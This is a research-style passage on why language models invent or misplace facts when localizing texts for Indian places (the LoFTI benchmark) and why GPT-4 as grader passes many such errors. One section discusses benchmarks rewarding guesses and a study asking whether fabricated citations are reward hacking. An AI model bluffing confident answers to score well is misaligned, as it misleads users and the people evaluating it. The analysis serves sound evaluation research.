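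Sonic launched in December 2011, not 2001. The claim that it was first is also wrong, because Cartoon Network began broadcasting in India in 1995 and Nickelodeon in 1999, both before 2001.

One reliable page about a channel is enough to check its launch date. Checking a claim that it was the first of its kind also requires its rivals' launch dates and a decision about which channels count as the same kind. Such claims are awkward to localize too, because usually only one entity in a country can hold a given first. If a model picks a suitable channel and then fills in the rest of the sentence, the claim will probably be false unless that channel really was first.

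When one language model rewrote the Johns Hopkins passage to describe the Indian Institute of Science, it kept the claim about the European research model, which is a carry-over. It correctly described the institute as a public research university in Bangalore, established in 1909, and the annotators accepted the institute as an exact match. It also softened the original's claim to be first, calling the institute one of the first of its kind in India.

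Comparing the rewrite with the reference text helps to find carry-overs, but a detail that matches may still be correct. "Research university" appears in both passages and is true of both institutions. When GPT-4 rewrote a passage about a Swiss waterfall with a drop of about 250 metres, it chose Jog Falls in Karnataka and gave the height as about 253 metres. That is the usual published height of Jog Falls, although it could be mistaken for a slightly altered Swiss figure.

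People can make this mistake as well. One reference text describes Rishi Sunak as Prime Minister of the United Kingdom and Leader of the Conservative Party since 2022. A target sentence in Simon and colleagues' appendix describes Narendra Modi as both Prime Minister of India and President of the Bharatiya Janata Party since 2014. Modi did become prime minister in 2014, but the party presidency is a separate post, which Amit Shah took that year. The Indian sentence kept the British arrangement, in which one person normally holds both positions.

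### A height marked wrong

Simon and colleagues illustrate wrong details with Mixtral's rewrite of the Swiss passage about the Reichenbach Falls. Mixtral replaced the falls with Dudhsagar Falls in Goa and gave a height of about 310 metres (1,017 feet), which the researchers identify as the error.

Current sources mostly support Mixtral. They commonly give 310 metres, and one ranking of Indian waterfalls lists Dudhsagar sixth at that height. Others give 320 metres, which is only about 3% more, and Mixtral's sentence did say "about". Waterfall heights are often estimates in any case. (One description of Jog Falls has a total height of 253 metres and a longest single drop of 254.)

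The annotators may have used a source with a different figure, or the usual figure may have changed since then. The table doesn't identify their source. On current evidence, the label looks wrong, or at least too strict.

A human label of this kind records whether a passage agreed with the source the annotator consulted. This works well for a launch date, which has one correct value. Sources can disagree about heights, sales and numbers of users, so annotators need a rule about which source to use and how large a difference to allow. The published guidelines require online evidence but set no tolerance for figures.

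One doubtful height is not enough to tell how often the labels are wrong, or whether they make the models look worse than they are. Another item suggests that the people approving answers can be too lenient. The task is to find a counterpart to *A Tale of Two Cities* in Cheruvathur, and the approved answer is David Davidar's *The House of Blue Mangoes*, which the target text sets in "Chevathar". If these are two different places, the approved novel is a misplaced entity.

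### How other classifications divide the errors

Simon and colleagues describe two main types of error. The first is "hallucinations", fictional entities or events that a model invents to suit the target location, which they saw mainly in Mixtral's output for states and cities. The second is "lack of fine-grained knowledge", where a model chooses an entity from a closely related category or a broader area, such as an Indian actor for Thanjavur. Both Mixtral and GPT-4 did this for states and cities.

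These two types correspond to invented and misplaced entities, and the paper gives no count of either. Neither type covers rewrites that name a suitable entity but get a detail about it wrong, which made up nearly half of GPT-4's failures. The second type is also named after a cause, insufficient knowledge, which could equally explain a wrong detail such as a founding date.

*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) presents a more detailed scheme, with six types of error, for answers to ordinary questions. Twenty students marked the errors in 600 responses from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. The researchers also used the six types to train an error-correcting model called FAVA. The shares in the table are ranges across the three models, and the last column compares the six types with the errors described above.

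| FAVA type | Example about the footballer Lionel Messi | Share of errors | Nearest error in a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: one wrong item, which a replacement would fix | Born on 12 June (it was 24 June) | 43–56% | Wrong detail |
| Relation: a wrong verb, preposition or adjective | Messi acquired the club PSG | 3–5% | Wrong detail |
| Sentence: the whole statement contradicts the evidence | He never captained Argentina | 16–20% | Carry-over or false claim of rank |
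| Invented: the thing doesn't exist | His famous "airplane kick" | 10–17% | Invented entity |
| Subjective: an opinion without universal validity | He is the best player in the world | 6–10% | No close match |
| Unverifiable: no evidence for or against | He sings to his family | 6–10% | Any detail without evidence |

"Entity" means something different in this scheme, covering wrong dates as well as wrong people and organisations. A larger difference is that FAVA's types don't account for the user's target location or a reference text. The Kamal Haasan answer might contain no errors under this scheme. The Nicotine passage would contain entity errors, and one correction would replace "Kolkata" with "Indore". That would make the sentence true but useless to someone who wanted a band from Kolkata. Correcting a misplaced entity requires rewriting the whole passage about a different subject.

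Carry-overs have no separate type either, since an ordinary answer has no original to copy from. Under FAVA, the European claim about the Indian Institute of Science would probably count as a sentence error. That label describes the text fairly, but it doesn't show that the mistake was probably copied from the original.

Annotators agree more readily that a sentence contains an error than on the error's type. In Mishra and colleagues' study, agreement was 75.1% on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on the exact type. *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) kept only the entity, relation and sentence types. GPT-4 inserted one error at a time into biographical sentences in English, Arabic and Turkish, and other models then had to name the type. Even with the original sentence beside the altered one, Microsoft's phi-4, one of the stronger models, named the type correctly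 for only 65.88% of the English pairs. Most models did worst on sentence errors, and GPT-4o often mistook these for entity errors.

The five questions used here have not been tested in this way. People applying them would probably disagree on some errors too, particularly on whether an error is a carry-over or another kind of wrong detail.

### Errors that occur together, and errors that are hard to notice

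If the model invents an entity, most of the other kinds of error no longer apply. A cartoonist who doesn't exist, for example, has no real dates to check the answer against. The other errors can occur in any combination. The answer about Nicotine gave the wrong city and the wrong singer. The answer about Sonic gave the wrong year and falsely claimed that it was first, a claim that was also carried over from Duronto TV.

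LoFTI's scores hide many of these combinations, because a wrong entity automatically sets the other scores to 0. One model replaced *A Tale of Two Cities* with "Kaalam Maarunnu Kaalangal", supposedly a 1916 novel by C. V. Raman Pillai. The annotators failed it for "wrong target location", which leaves open whether Pillai wrote a book with that title and whether the date and setting are right.

Mishra and colleagues argue that a wrong entity, in their broad sense, is usually evident and can be corrected with a single reference, whereas a fabricated one requires a search across several sources. FAVA's results partly support this. The researchers measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of errors a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On two sets of model outputs, FAVA scored 54.5 and 57.3 for entity errors. For inventions it scored 16.7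 and 52.2, so the gap was much smaller on the second set. By default, the system consulted only five retrieved documents, which is often too few to establish that something doesn't exist.

For a human reader, the order may well be reversed. An editor who doesn't recognise a cartoonist's name has some reason to search for it, even if the search is inconclusive for an obscure person in a small town. Nickelodeon Sonic is a real children's channel in India, and a search will turn up plenty of evidence for it. The real name makes the whole sentence look better supported than it is, and "2001" looks no more suspicious than "2011". One page would correct the year, but the reader has little reason to open it. This is a judgement about how people read, not a measured result.

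Carry-overs are easier to spot for someone who has both texts. A teacher who compares the passage on the Indian Institute of Science with the one on Johns Hopkins can see that both mention the European model and ask whether it belongs in the new one. The pupils receive only the new passage, where the claim appears alongside a correct city and founding year.

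## Why models invent instead of leaving a gap

A model that doesn't know when a company was founded could leave the date out, give only the decade, or reply that it knows of no suitable company. In the examples Simon and colleagues published, the models wrote a complete passage every time. Several causes probably contribute, but the LoFTI results give direct evidence for only some of them. The others are inferred from experiments with other tasks or are conjecture.

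### A form with no blank option

A rewrite that keeps the structure of the reference text needs a value for each detail in it. For the Ford passage, these details include a founder and an exact date. Suppose a model gets each detail right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all k details are right is then p^k. With p = 0.9 and five details, this is 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, so the model writes a passage with at least one error about four times out of ten. With ten details, the chance of an error-free passage falls to 0.35.

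Real details aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. A model is much more accurate about some entities than others. If it gets every detail right for half of them and 80% of the details right for the other half, it averages 90%, but it gets all five details right in 66% of passages. Details also differ in difficulty. A model with a 99% chance of getting each of four easy details right and a 54% chance of getting an exact date right also averages 90%, but it gets all five right in only 52% of passages. Some errors also make others unavoidable. If a model invents a cartoonist, any dates it gives for him will be false too.

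The best evidence that the form of the rewriting task itself causes errors is that Mixtral did much better on LoFTI's question-answering task, where it could choose which facts to state. However, the two tasks used different sets of items, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

The LoFTI prompt gives the model no way to decline and is also worded as if a counterpart exists. Nobody has tested how this wording affects rewrites, but there is evidence from direct questions. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a very large collection of text, then asked models about them.

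When asked whether an invented thing existed, six small open-weight models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time. When asked what its name meant, which presumes that it exists, they failed 33.4% of the time. A request for a counterpart in a small town resembles the second question because it also presumes that there is something to describe. The failure rate varied more between models than between wordings, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Models that often declined to describe invented things also tended to decline more often when the thing was real.

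Adding "or write 'none found'" to the LoFTI prompt may not be enough on its own to stop a model from inventing facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an anecdote about one model, DeepSeek-V3. The researchers asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Searching backwards from a place

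One LoFTI item requires a counterpart in Khandra to Eric Lemming, a Swedish athlete who competed at four Olympics between 1900 and 1912, mostly in throwing and jumping events. GPT-4 answered with Milkha Singh, "an Indian track and field athlete from Khandra" who ran the 400 metres. Milkha Singh was a famous runner, not a thrower, and Simon and colleagues give his home as Chandigarh. Mixtral named Surendra Kumar Singh and described him as a shot-putter and javelin thrower, but Simon and colleagues identify him as a politician from Madhya Pradesh.

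Neeraj Chopra would have been a very good answer. He won the Olympic javelin title in Tokyo in 2021 and comes from Khandra, a village in the Panipat district of Haryana. (There is also a Khandra in West Bengal, and the prompt gives only the name.) Lemming was also an Olympic javelin champion, so the two match on the event as well as the sport. Chopra's win was among the biggest sports stories in India that year, and the version of GPT-4 in the test came out more than two years later. Its training data almost certainly included many articles about him, some of which mentioned his village.

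Models may have trouble recalling a person from a place and a role because training text usually gives the name first. An article about Neeraj Chopra usually starts with his name and then gives his birthplace, so a model learning to predict the next word is trained much more often to produce "Khandra" after "Neeraj Chopra comes from" than to produce "Neeraj Chopra" after "a famous athlete from Khandra is". The LoFTI prompt requires the second kind of prediction, since it supplies a place and a role and the model has to produce the name.

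Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on made-up statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could complete statements in the direction they had seen, but failed when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. GPT-4 correctly named a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

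Like the question about Pfeiffer, the Khandra item gives an obscure clue to a famous answer. But the reversal curse applies to facts learned in training, not to text in the prompt. If a prompt contains a sentence about Chopra and his village, a model can easily identify either one from the other.

Later work supports the explanation based on word order. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*, trained models on artificial biographies and found that the models could almost never identify a person from their attributes, whatever the prompt. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and in reverse, with names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. Ordinary training text can also present facts in both orders when the subject is well known. People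 write lists of Indian car makers as well as articles about Tata Motors, but few write lists of athletes from Khandra.

For localization this remains a conjecture, although it fits the LoFTI results, in which the choice of entity worsened most as the target location became more specific. Small places also have fewer suitable people, which would produce the same pattern. A simple test would be to ask GPT-4 where Neeraj Chopra comes from. If it answers "Khandra", it has the fact but can't produce his name when given the village, and if it doesn't, it lacks the fact.

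A model can partly get round the problem by turning the search into a series of forward questions. It can list Indian javelin throwers, recall where each one comes from, and keep the one from Khandra. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can do this. The LoFTI format made it harder because it put the new sentence before the reason. GPT-4 had already named Milkha Singh when it started to explain the choice.

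### Thin records and misplaced facts

Sometimes the model may never have learned the fact. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models for national statistics such as population and carbon dioxide emissions and compared the answers with World Bank data. Error rates were about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. But unlike LoFTI, *WorldBench* used the same questions for every country, so differences in subject matter can't explain the gap. It covers only national statistics, though, and a model may make more errors about the history of a small-town school than about the population of Mali.

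Even when training data contains the right fact, a model may not link it to the right place. *MAPLE* examines this problem with LocalNewsQA, a set of 18,700 multiple-choice questions in English, based on news from 17 countries. Of these, 17,000 name the country and 1,700 leave it out, as in "Which agency releases census numbers?" For each question without a country, the model is told which country applies, first one and then another, and passes only if it favours the right answer both times. A model that gives the American answer both times fails, although it would get half marks if each answer were scored separately.

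To see whether training could help, the researchers trained their own models from scratch on news articles. For one version, they put the web address, country and continent at the top of each article. For another, they used the same articles without these labels. They then gave both versions the country and continent with each test question.

| Model size | Switched answers, trained without labels | Switched answers, trained with labels |
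|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The labels helped by only two or three percentage points, and using the larger model helped far more. Even the best model failed to switch on about three quarters of the pairs. A model this small may never have learned one of the two answers, rather than having learned both and mixed them up, as *MAPLE* suggests models often do.

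The web address provided most of the benefit in predicting news text, probably because it often contains a country code or the name of a local newspaper. Developers usually strip addresses from training text, which removes a clue about where each fact applies. Labels couldn't make up for missing articles. Models trained without articles from a whole continent predicted text from that continent worse, with or without labels.

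The evidence that models know less about some places and fail to switch between them comes from related tasks. LoFTI prompts always name the target location, which should make them easier than LocalNewsQA's ambiguous questions. But even with the location named, GPT-4 moved Milkha Singh to Khandra, and Llama 3.3 moved an Indore band to Kolkata. The largest MAPLE model has 3 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether labels would still help a model the size of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion.

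### Rewards for guessing

A model that lacks a fact, such as a date, could learn to write "I don't know", so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why it invents one. Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages of training make that answer less likely.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Their argument compares writing a true statement with a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the sorting goes badly, the writing must go badly too:

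error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

The sorting test uses an even mix of valid statements and errors. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. The middle term is tiny for exact dates, because a span of 50 years contains about 18,000 wrong dates for the founding of a company and only one right one.

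A model can't work out the day a car maker was incorporated from other facts about the company. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, and show that the error rate on them should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many things appear only once in a sample, that implies many others don't appear at all.

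Kalai and colleagues don't discuss localization, but their argument bears on it. Einstein's birthday appears on thousands of pages, but the opening date of a library in Thanjavur may appear on one page or none. A rewrite for a small place relies heavily on rarely recorded facts like the library's date, so a model would be prone to getting dates wrong for such places even if its training text had no errors.

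The second stage, post-training, turns the model into an assistant and could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

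LoFTI also gives no credit for refusing. A refusal would score 0 on every measure because it contains no suitable entity, and so would a passage about a cartoonist who doesn't exist. The benchmark measures the problem, but training a model to maximise its scores would reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state how confident a model must be before it answers. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects to score

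p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. For 0.75 it is 3. (The paper gives 2, apparently a slip.)

Such a rule would be demanding if applied to a whole passage. If a model is 90% confident in each of five independent details, the chance that all five are right is only 59%, so at a threshold of 0.75 the model should decline. Alternatively, it could include only two details, which gives an 81% chance that both are right. Three would bring the chance down to 73%, just below the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that treating a long answer as simply right or wrong is crude, and that counting its errors would be more natural.

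One dispute about this account is whether hallucination can be avoided at all. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts this account with a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a non-hallucinating system is easy to build, since it could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer, which presumably includes "I don't know". For someone editing a textbook, a blank is clearly better than an invented date, so the definition that allows refusals is more useful here.

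It is harder to establish whether the rewards cause the guessing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested versions of the same open-weight models from different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Across the models, the rate of made-up citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Explicitly asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, by 47.8 percentage points more than in models that had only been pretrained.

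That fits the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported, but another prediction failed. The study included questions with well-known sources, questions about real but obscure works that a model probably can't recall, and questions for which no correct citation exists. If post-training rewards bluffing, fabrication should have risen most on the last two kinds, but it didn't. Naboulsi concludes that the results could be explained just as well by models having learned to follow instructions, which would lead them to supply citations when asked.

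The same alternative explanation applies to localization, perhaps more strongly. A user who supplies a passage with a founder and a date, and asks for an equivalent, is in effect requesting a founder and a date, and post-training teaches models to comply. To determine whether models fill in these details because graders rewarded guesses or because the user asked for them, researchers would have to change the rewards during training, which Naboulsi didn't do. The mathematics of the scoring rule is not in doubt, but the role of rewards in localized rewrites is still conjecture.

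### Recognising a name

Models have some internal information about which facts they can recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found it in Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable patterns. Some patterns were active when the prompt named a film, city, song or sports player that the model could recall facts about, and others were active for unfamiliar names. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" pattern, the model refused questions about familiar people, and when they strengthened the "known" pattern, it invented answers about unfamiliar ones.

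In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how groups of internal features affected one another as Claude 3.5 Haiku answered, and found a similar arrangement. By default, the model tended to decline to answer, but features for familiar names suppressed that tendency. The model therefore answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan but said that it couldn't answer for Michael Batkin, an invented name.

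The refusal mechanism failed when the name was familiar but the requested fact wasn't. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he hadn't written. Recognising his name was apparently enough to switch off the refusal. Mixtral's wrong launch year for Nickelodeon Sonic could have a similar cause, since the channel is real and widely mentioned, but nobody has examined Mixtral's internal activity on that item.

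These experiments put the doubtful name in the user's question. In a localization request, the user usually supplies familiar names, such as Ford and India, and the model supplies the doubtful name itself. If recognizing familiar names suppresses refusal, this may happen before the model has chosen a counterpart. Once it has written "Padmashri Rahul Aware", it is partway through a sentence, and biographers in the training text rarely stop to say that their subject may not exist. The name may also seem familiar because it consists of common Indian names, or because it belongs to a real wrestler.

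This is conjecture, and the opposite is possible. The "unknown" pattern might appear as soon as the model has written an unfamiliar name, but have no effect on what the model writes next. Jung and Gonen's results hint at this, because their models often answered that a thing did not exist, yet described it when a question presupposed that it did. Researchers could test this by comparing a model's internal activity on the same name when the user supplies it and when the model generates it.

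### Copying from the reference text

A model that guessed at random would almost never produce the original's exact date, so carry-overs need a further explanation. The original text is in the prompt, and models are good at repeating what is in a prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and raise the probability of whatever followed them. This helps keep names consistent through a long text. In localization, however, keeping the original's sentence form recreates the phrases that came before the original's facts, which can make the model more likely to repeat those facts.

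An example sentence in one of Simon and colleagues' prompts shows how far this can go. The reference text describes the derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023 at 8:55 p.m., when 38 cars of a freight train carrying hazardous materials left the track. The localized sentence puts the accident in Andhra Pradesh but keeps the date, the hour, the 38 cars and the hazardous materials. Only the railway's name, the place and the time zone have changed. Another prompt in the same paper contains the details of a real rail accident in Andhra Pradesh, which happened on 29 October 2023 at around 7 p.m. and involved two passenger trains. (The paper doesn't state whether a person or a model wrote the false sentence.)

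In the planted-name experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o restored only a small share of the true names, which also suggests that the prompt strongly influences what a model writes. However, those tasks required faithfulness to the text, so keeping the planted name was usually correct. Localization requires changing the text, and the model has to work out, detail by detail, which words to keep.

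Copying from the prompt probably explains carried-over details such as the Indian Institute of Science's European model. When the reference text is American, though, such details could instead come from the models' tendency to default to American answers, which LocQA measured. Both causes would produce the same words, so ordinary LoFTI outputs can't distinguish them.

### An experiment to separate the causes

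Researchers could separate most of these causes by giving one model the same LoFTI items several times and changing one part of the prompt each time.

| Change to the prompt | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|
| Name the counterpart | The model had trouble finding the entity |
| Supply correct facts about the named counterpart | The model lacked the details or couldn't recall them |
| Permit blank slots and the answer "none found" | The demand for a complete passage caused inventions |
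| Replace the original's facts with labels such as "[date]" | The model was copying from the reference text |

Part of the first comparison has already been done. Mixtral had each counterpart's name when it drafted the dataset and still made factual errors, so finding the counterpart can't be the whole problem. Simon and colleagues didn't report how many drafts had errors, so we can't tell how much the name helped.

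A model that fails to name the right counterpart may lack the fact or may be unable to search backwards for it. To find out which, the researchers would also ask a forward question for every item with a wrong entity, such as where Neeraj Chopra comes from. A correct answer would suggest that the direction of the search was the problem. They could also ask about each detail separately. If the model gives the right founding date when asked directly but the wrong one in a rewrite, it knows the date but fails to use it when rewriting.

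A test of permission to leave blanks should count both the false claims and the correct passages that are lost, because a model that always answers "none found" makes no false claims. Researchers should also test changes in combination, at a minimum permission to leave blanks with and without the counterpart's name. If the conjecture about familiar names is right, permission should help more when the user supplies the name, because the model can then recognise an unfamiliar one before it starts to write.

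The researchers could learn more about copying from planted values than from labels. They could change the 38 cars in the Ohio text to 41, a number the model can't have learned from reports of the accident. If the Indian version then mentioned 41 cars, the number would have come from the prompt, while 38 would have come from training.

The set would need to be large. With about 60% of passages correct, a score on 250 items is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, and a score on all 1,100 by about 3. Comparing the same items across prompts would reduce this uncertainty somewhat, but people would still have to check 4,400 passages for four new versions of the full set. Testing the effect of rewards would require training two copies of a model that differ only in whether training penalizes a wrong answer more than a blank, because changing the prompt doesn't change the rewards the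 model was trained on.

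## Why graders pass invented facts

Human grading is expensive, so people who check localized rewrites often use an automatic score or a second language model instead. Both methods produce *false passes*, which are wrong rewrites that a grader marks as correct. When GPT-4 graded Llama 3.3's city-level rewrites in LoFTI, it seems to have accepted more than half of the wrong entities.

### Checks on form

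A fluency score can't separate true passages from invented ones, because both read well. Simon and colleagues ran UniEval, a program that rates text quality, on all the rewrites from two models. Mixtral scored 0.93 for fluency and GPT-4 scored 0.94, although annotators had found 35% of Mixtral's passages fully correct and 62% of GPT-4's.

Scores that compare a text with an approved version have a similar weakness. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) had models correct a wrong term in a scientific answer and scored the corrections with BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Several models scored above 0.85, but even the best got only 28% of its corrections exactly right. A rewrite that gives Tata Motors' incorporation date as 1 September 1954 would presumably also score well, since it differs from the correct version by only two digits.

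Another simple check is to look for foreign names left over from the original. The false derailment sentence from the previous section would pass, because none of the details it kept from the Ohio accident looks American.

Simon and colleagues use that same sentence in the prompt that shows GPT-4 how to grade common questions (CQ). The question is "Can you mention a train accident?", and the worked solution gives the sentence a score of 1 because it mentions a derailment and places it in Andhra Pradesh. Human annotators had to meet a stricter standard under their guidelines, which required them to make sure the answers were factually correct.

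The sentences in the prompt's other two examples also fail because they don't fit the question. One doesn't mention two satellites, and the other describes Amitabh Bachchan in protagonist roles when the question was about antagonists. No example fails for being untrue, so the examples do little to make GPT-4 mark an untrue answer wrong.

### How LoFTI's model grader works

GPT-4 grades a rewrite in up to four steps, each with its own prompt.

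1. It reads the rewrite and extracts the name of the entity.
2. It receives that name together with the target location, the category and the one counterpart stored in the dataset. It gives 2 for an exact match, 1 for another suitable entity of the same kind in the target location, and 0 otherwise. Both 1 and 2 count as a correct entity (EC).
3. If the entity passes, it decides whether the rewrite answers each common question.
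4. If the entity passes, it also judges the facts. For an exact match, it compares the rewrite with the approved sentence and uses its own knowledge for anything extra. For any other entity, it gets the approved sentence only as an example.

None of these prompts contains anything retrieved from the web. The second also omits the rewrite, so GPT-4 has to judge an unfamiliar name from only a category and a place.

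The stored counterpart therefore helps only when the model chose it. About three quarters of the items have more than three suitable counterparts. A model picking at random from four suitable entities would match the stored one a quarter of the time. Models probably match it more often than that, because both models and annotators tend to choose famous names. Simon and colleagues don't report how often the two matched.

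In the fourth prompt, the stored counterpart is Prosenjit Chatterjee, a Bengali film actor, but the rewrite is about a different actor, Badshah Moitra. The prompt gives GPT-4 a correct sentence about Chatterjee's career and asks whether the passage about Moitra is true. Facts about Chatterjee's career can't show whether it is, so GPT-4 has to answer from memory.

Even an exact match doesn't guarantee a strict comparison. In one worked example, the rewrite credits the actress Manju Warrier with four Kerala State Film Awards and a National Film Award. The approved sentence doesn't specify how many state awards she won, and the only National Film Awards recognition it lists is a special mention by the jury. The worked solution still gives the rewrite a score of 1, with the explanation that all the details match.

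Model graders do much better when they have a complete list of correct answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model graded short answers against the full set of correct answers to each question. It agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of questions with one correct answer and 99.3% of those with several. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a model grader on questions about legislation, each with an official answer. People judged 28% of the answers to be wrong, and the grader passed only about 3% of those. Its more common mistake was failing correct answers as too vague.

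These graders had to compare two texts, which models do well. For most LoFTI items, GPT-4 had no relevant text to compare with. Even with a reference answer, a grader can make mistakes if it relies on what it learned in training instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this problem.

### A band that doesn't exist

One LoFTI item requires a Delhi counterpart to the Free Spirits, an American band credited as the first jazz-rock group. The Free Spirits recorded their first album in 1966 and released it in 1967. The stored answer is Indian Ocean, a fusion band. Mixtral instead wrote about "The Mystic Moods", supposedly one of the first bands in India to combine jazz and rock. In its passage, the band recorded its first album, "A New Dawn", in 1972 and released it in 1973. The human annotators scored the passage 0 because the band doesn't exist. GPT-4 gave it full marks for the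 entity, both questions and the facts.

GPT-4's reasons mostly repeat its input. It accepted the entity because The Mystic Moods "is also a music band based in India", but the prompt already contained that category and location. It accepted the facts because, it said, the passage accurately describes the band's "origin, genre, and album details", but that only lists what the passage covers. It mentioned no singer, record label or concert from outside the text, so its reasons don't show that it had any other information about the band.

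A worked example in the entity prompt gives a more useful, checkable reason. It rejects Haw Par Villa as an Indian amusement park because the park is in Singapore. The prompts also put the score before the reason, so GPT-4 had already written the score of 1 before it started to explain.

*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) describes a similar case in which GPT-4.1 wrongly passed an answer. The model was grading other models' answers without internet access, and it had been right 75.2% of the time on an existing hallucination test. The answer cited a Wall Street Journal article about the Warriors, a basketball team, playing only in California. The article did not exist, but GPT-4.1 accepted the answer because the citation was plausible. The researchers had told it to judge the claim and disregard the citation.

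A closed-book grader that doesn't recognise a name can fail everything unfamiliar or pass everything that sounds reasonable. That choice affects a large share of what models write. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a random sample of claims against Wikipedia and selected web pages. The sources supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted about 1%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 30.5%. A grader that failed only contradicted claims would pass nearly 99% of the sample, while one that required online evidence, as the LoFTI annotators did, would pass about 68%.

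### GPT-4's grades beside people's

Simon and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 grade the same 250 items, so comparing the grades gives an estimate of how many wrong entities GPT-4 let through. The difference is clearest for Llama 3.3. Its EC from human graders fell from 0.79 for India as a whole to 0.65 for states and 0.50 for cities, while its EC from GPT-4 barely changed, at 0.79, 0.80 and 0.78. Based on GPT-4's grades alone, Llama would appear to handle cities about as well as the whole country.

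Let t be the share of rewrites with the right entity according to people, and G the share that GPT-4 passes. Let s be the share of right entities that GPT-4 passes, and f the *false-pass rate*, the share of wrong entities that it passes. Then

G = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Since s can't be more than 1, it follows that

f ≥ (G − t) ÷ (1 − t)

For Llama's city rewrites, this gives (0.78 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.56, so GPT-4 passed at least 56% of the wrong entities. If it also failed 10% of the correct ones, the false-pass rate would be 66%. The table shows the same calculation for every system at city level. Two of the systems are versions of Mixtral that used web evidence, one to edit its first attempt and the other to write a new one.

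| System, city-level items | EC, people | EC, GPT-4 | Lowest possible false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral, edited with web evidence | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral, rewritten with web evidence | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The samples are small. On the subset's roughly 80 city items, Llama produced about 40 wrong entities, so its 56% figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. GPT-4 produced about 20, so its figure is only a rough guide.

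Two other sets of grades show the same pattern, though. GPT-4 also graded Mixtral's rewrites on all 1,100 items, and the lowest possible false-pass rate rose from 14% for India to 22% for states and 28% for cities. In the question-answering task, it rose from 11% to 38% and then 44%. GPT-4 gave more false passes in the places where models also make more errors.

The averages for the 250 items are less alarming for factual correctness than for entities.

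| System | EC, people | EC, GPT-4 | CQ, people | CQ, GPT-4 | FC, people | FC, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral, edited | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Mixtral, rewritten | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
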